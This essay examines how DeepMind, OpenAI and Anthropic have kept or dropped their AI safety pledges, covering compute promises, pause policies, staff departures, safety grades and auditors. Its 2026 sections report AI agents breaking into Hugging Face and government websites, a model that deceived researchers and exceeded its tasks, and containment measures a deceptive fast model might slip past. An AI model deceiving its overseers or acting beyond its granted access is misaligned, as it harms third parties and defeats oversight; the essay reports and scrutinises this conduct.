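Shane Legg was worried about superintelligence before he co-founded DeepMind. He ended his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), by suggesting that such a machine would come close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert a disaster. In 2011, a year after founding DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, he told an interviewer on the forum LessWrong that AI was "my number 1 risk for this century". He also feared that by the time most researchers took the danger seriously, companies and governments might panic and start an arms race.

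DeepMind's founders tried to turn their concern into rules. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders got Google to agree to an ethics board, but Google never said who sat on it. According to the Wall Street Journal, they then spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, arguing that no single company should control such powerful AI. The talks failed in 2021. In 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and Hassabis defended the change, citing global competition. The founders were probably sincere, but after selling the company they no longer had the power to enforce their wishes.

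OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, partly because its founders didn't trust Google with AGI. In an email to Elon Musk that May, later made public in a lawsuit, Sam Altman doubted anyone could stop AI from being developed and thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI's announcement in December warned that human-level AI could do enormous damage if built or used incorrectly.

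The OpenAI Charter (2018) makes a much more specific promise. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would give up a great deal by keeping this promise, but it alone decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to qualify. Several companies now have models of similar ability, and OpenAI is still competing with all of them.

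In 2021, people who thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety left and founded Anthropic. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that some dangers may appear only in very capable models, so safety researchers need to study such models. It admitted that nobody yet knew how to make very powerful AI reliably helpful, honest and harmless. It also wrote that it generally did not publish its work on more capable AI because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

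Anthropic backed this up once by delaying the release of its model Claude, which may have lost it the chance to launch the first famous chatbot. It had trained the first version by the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but kept it for safety research. It released Claude only in 2023, when the model was no longer so far ahead of what the public could already use. But ChatGPT set off a commercial race anyway, and Anthropic then joined it.

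### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team and gave themselves four years. OpenAI promised them "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Compute means computing power, the resource AI researchers compete for most.

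The Next Web describes this as a pledge of 20% of the company's compute, but the promise covered only the compute OpenAI had already secured. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023 and tripled that number every year, the team's 20,000 chips would fall from 20% of the total to about 7% after one year, 2% after two and less than 1% after three. Even so, it was a precise public promise of something valuable, which is rare in this field, and outsiders could later ask whether OpenAI had kept it.

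OpenAI seems not to have given its Superalignment team the 20% share of computing power it had promised. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn of Fortune, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, reported that the team never received this share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Sutskever and Leike had both resigned that month, and OpenAI had already dissolved the team, ten months into its four-year programme. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported Leike's complaint that safety had lost out to products. Leike, who soon joined Anthropic, also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

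OpenAI later broke up two more teams with related work. According to The Next Web, it disbanded the AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its leader Miles Brundage resigned, and the Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left. He described a "chilling effect" on those who wanted to publish research about AGI's risks. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

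Safety work can continue after a company dissolves the team responsible for it, and safety researchers who sit with the engineers building a model may influence it more than a separate department could. But dissolving the team makes the pledge harder to check, because outsiders can't add up the compute that many teams use partly for safety. OpenAI could have published the total to show that it was keeping the pledge in another form.

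### Rules about when to stop

Since 2023 the leading companies have also written down what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI for dangerous abilities, compared these documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that the companies describe when they will test a model, how they will avoid underestimating its abilities, and under what conditions they will halt development because safeguards aren't ready. They also mention internal and external oversight.

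Under its *Preparedness Framework*, for example, OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous ability, such as hacking, until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can reject this advice, though a board committee oversees their decisions.

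The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This makes some sense, since withholding a model achieves little when customers can buy an equally dangerous one elsewhere. But if every company had the same exception, one company releasing such a system would allow all the others to relax their requirements.

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023 and promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made little sense to bind itself alone while competitors were racing ahead. Kaplan may be right, but a careful company makes such a promise because it expects this pressure later. Anthropic still has a policy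 about when to slow down, but it now has more discretion to decide that it doesn't need to.

### The models OpenAI held back

OpenAI had to apply its own rules in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI didn't know about the break-in until a week later. It then paused the training of new models for two weeks, monitored its agents more closely, and improved the isolation of its test environments to keep agents from getting out.

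Meanwhile, OpenAI's tests suggested that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking, and the company paused parts of its work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this perhaps the first public example of a leading company slowing a model because it might threaten computer security. On 18 August OpenAI announced more changes. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had moved resources to safety, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reported that it had put its largest planned training run on hold.

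OpenAI had written down a threshold, and when a model came near it, the company slowed down as promised. This is the best evidence so far that such rules have some effect, but it is hard to tell how much because the break-in happened at almost the same time. Any company whose agents had just attacked another firm would probably have stopped to find out why, even without a written policy.

The new precautions also require more compute. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) puts the extra compute for safety monitoring at about 20%. If every monitored experiment needs 1.2 times as much compute, a company with a fixed number of chips can run only about 83% (1/1.2) as many experiments. That is a considerable sacrifice if OpenAI keeps it up. But the extra compute is used to monitor models, not to research how to make them trustworthy, which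 was the Superalignment team's purpose.

The delays were short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the slowdown became public (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). On 28 August, it had begun to train a model significantly more powerful than Astra (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). If this was the run it had put on hold, the hold ended ten days after the announcement.

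In September OpenAI disclosed further cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including by entering government websites without permission. It paused training of its most advanced models again and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). A week later it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters story published by CNA, cited a Wall Street Journal report that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal tests.

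GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond the tasks they gave it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Persistence makes an assistant more useful but can also lead it to work around restrictions, and OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence against its unauthorised behaviour.

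OpenAI gave up a product that it had planned to sell within weeks, while facing fierce competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. But its commercial interests also partly favored that decision. Customers don't want an assistant that deceives them or opens accounts without permission, and another break-in could have damaged the share sale. The loss also didn't last very long, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. We would learn more about the effect of safety commitments from a case in which customers loved the model and it endangered only other people.

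OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the stricter requirements for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI says these requirements are slowing its releases. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, reports that OpenAI now trains models in environments with no internet connection. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically. Staff can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

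These are specific enough for an inspector to test, unlike a promise to take safety seriously. But they deal mostly with containing a model. A machine could do a great deal in 35 seconds if it thought much faster than people do, and one that hides its aims might give nobody a reason to press the button.

OpenAI has also set itself a standard that it doesn't yet meet. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any of their most advanced training runs. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed arguments from evidence that aircraft makers and nuclear operators use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, because each new level of AI ability brings unexpected behaviour.

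### The people who left

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation. He said Anthropic's staff had, but believed they must reach superintelligence first because no rival would be as careful. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't make this decision alone.

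Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he had also just criticised. This makes it unlikely that he spoke out for money. But he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, though he worried that it would have to cut corners later. His testimony is therefore stronger evidence that the companies are taking an unacceptable risk than that Anthropic breaks its promises.

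Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It cited its tests for dangerous abilities and its policy on when to slow down. But Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

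It is to Anthropic's credit that employees can write this in public and keep their jobs. Still, it is remarkable that a company is building towards superintelligence when the person in charge of making it safe says there is no plan.

OpenAI lost more senior people. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; Joshua Achiam, the former head of mission alignment; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. According to Digital Market Reports, by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

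People leave jobs for many reasons, and growing companies often replace their managers. Jain, who held Heidecke's old post by September, explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, so the departures had not stopped OpenAI from holding back a model. Robinson's complaint deserves more weight than most because he wrote about the safety tests and had to know what they found. A detailed account from him of what went wrong would be more useful than a general verdict on the culture.

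On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Whether this is good advice depends partly on who would replace the people who leave. The danger may increase if a careful researcher resigns and the company hires a careless one, but if two hundred resign together, the company can't easily replace them and may have to change its plans. People who leave can also speak more freely. According to the headline of issue 81 of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, Coxon's resignation brought AI risk to public attention.

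Axios reported on 24 November that many employees who remain at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. It said both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to contain or control these models in tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Axios did not show how many employees hold each view, so "many" could mean dozens or thousands.

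Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A company that keeps a dangerous model off the market loses sales, but it may gain more than it loses by using the model to design the next one, so withholding a release is weaker evidence of a commitment to safety. Keeping the model internal would protect the public from customers who misuse it, but not from the model itself. Anthropic likewise told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and added that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

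### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, FLI gathered evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a company questionnaire. The indicators cover six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Eight independent experts then graded eight companies in each area, and FLI averaged the grades.

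Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, got a D or D−. No company got above a D on existential safety, which covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI at least as capable as people. This agrees with what Hubinger wrote about his own employer nine months later.

The average hides a company's weakness on existential safety. On the usual American scale, where a B is worth 3 points and a D is worth 1, a company with five Bs and a D on existential safety averages (5 × 3 + 1)/6, or about 2.7. That is a B-minus, even though existential safety is the category that matters most if the company succeeds. Someone who cares mainly about extinction should look at the existential safety grade and ignore the overall one.

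After the July 2025 edition, Google DeepMind objected that the Index left out much of its safety work. This is a fair complaint about any grade that depends on published evidence. Such grades also let a company raise its score by publishing more without becoming safer. Critics can also say that FLI benefits from low grades because it wants stricter rules, though outside experts assign the grades. The Index also doesn't account for how powerful each company's models are, and a careless company with a weak model may be less dangerous than a fairly careful one with the strongest model in the world.

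OpenAI's grade rose from a D+ in December 2024 to a C+ a year later, but FLI changed the indicators in between, so part of the rise may come from the new method. Both grades predate the break-in at Hugging Face, and they mainly measure what companies had promised and disclosed before their agents seriously tested those commitments.

### Auditors by 31 December

An auditor with access to a company's systems could learn much more than a panel that reads its website. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They must also have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These deadlines come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September.

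The Accord is voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline breaks its promise but not the law. Several of the six have had safety teams for years, so the auditors are the important part. Oddly, the companies are to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. They will also choose and pay the people who inspect them. Accountants work this way too, but they have professional rules, legal duties and regulators who have learned from a long history of scandals. It will matter a great deal whether AI auditors can test unreleased models, talk to staff in private and publish what they find.

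OpenAI says it wants binding rules as well. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), its chief global affairs officer, called for compulsory national safety requirements and endorsed four Californian bills. One would create a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and another would set standards for AI auditors. He admitted that OpenAI had not supported some of these bills before, and said the recent jump in AI's abilities had led it to change its position.

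Supporting a law is much easier than obeying one, and a law that applies to everyone wouldn't put OpenAI at a disadvantage to its rivals. Lehane also wants the strictest rules to apply only to the few companies with the most capable systems, which counts against the suspicion that OpenAI is trying to overburden small competitors with paperwork. Legislators will be better able to judge OpenAI's sincerity once a bill would force it to delay something.

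OpenAI has since suggested how companies could slow down together. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which OpenAI says that pausing its own training and testing put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI proposes a series of thresholds that no company may pass until it has shown that its safeguards work. One way to tell when a model reaches a threshold would be to measure its perplexity, which is how badly it predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones.

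Perplexity is hard to dispute when everyone measures it on the same text, which helps when rivals don't trust each other. But it measures ability rather than safety, so it can show when a company should stop for a safety check, but not whether the company has passed. OpenAI has not yet said where the first threshold should be or what would count as passing. The companies have also discussed auditing each other, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for signs of misalignment. Competitors have the skill and motive to find each other's faults, but also a motive to keep quiet about faults they share.

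### Does a safety-minded company help, or just join the race?

OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's wanted an alternative to OpenAI. Each group thought the most careful people should lead AI development. As a result, there are three rich companies where there might have been one or two. In the race model, adding a team usually makes disaster more likely.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two companies are equally likely to build the first superintelligence, and each would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A third, more careful company joins them, with the same chance of winning but only a 10% risk. The average risk falls from 20% to about 16.7%. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry and adds more than 3.3 percentage points to that average, the world would have been safer without the newcomer.

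The newcomer can do more good if its rivals follow its example. If they copy enough of its precautions to cut their own risk to 15%, the average falls to about 13.3%, and founding the company is worthwhile unless competition adds more than 6.7 percentage points of risk. If the newcomer is no more careful than its rivals, it does not lower the average, and any extra hurry only adds risk.

Some evidence suggests that when one AI company makes a safety commitment, others copy it. Anthropic published its policy on dangerous abilities in September 2023, OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But governments were asking for such policies at the same time, and all three companies may have been responding to them. Anthropic's founders, and later Leike, also came to Anthropic from OpenAI, so some of the caution that Anthropic gained was lost to OpenAI.

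The events of August 2026 don't fit either account well. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its work days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down. Anthropic, which was founded for safety, carried on. It may have been right about its safeguards, but by 9 September, according to Nolan, it had also taken steps to pause training while it investigated unauthorised acts by its own models.

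Internal messages from OpenAI and Google would help show whether Anthropic speeds up the race or makes other companies safer. They might show that a company hurried out a model because Anthropic was about to launch one, or that its engineers adopted one of Anthropic's precautions because customers or recruits had started to expect it. Lawsuits have already made some of OpenAI's early emails public, and both OpenAI and Anthropic will have to describe their risks to investors before they sell shares to the public.

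How Anthropic used a long lead would be just as informative. If it gained a year on its rivals and spent most of that year on safety, its founders' argument would look much stronger. If it spent the year extending its lead, it would be behaving like any other competitor. And if it withheld a profitable model that failed the company's own tests while a rival was selling an equally dangerous one, even Coxon might have to admit that its commitments had changed its behavior.
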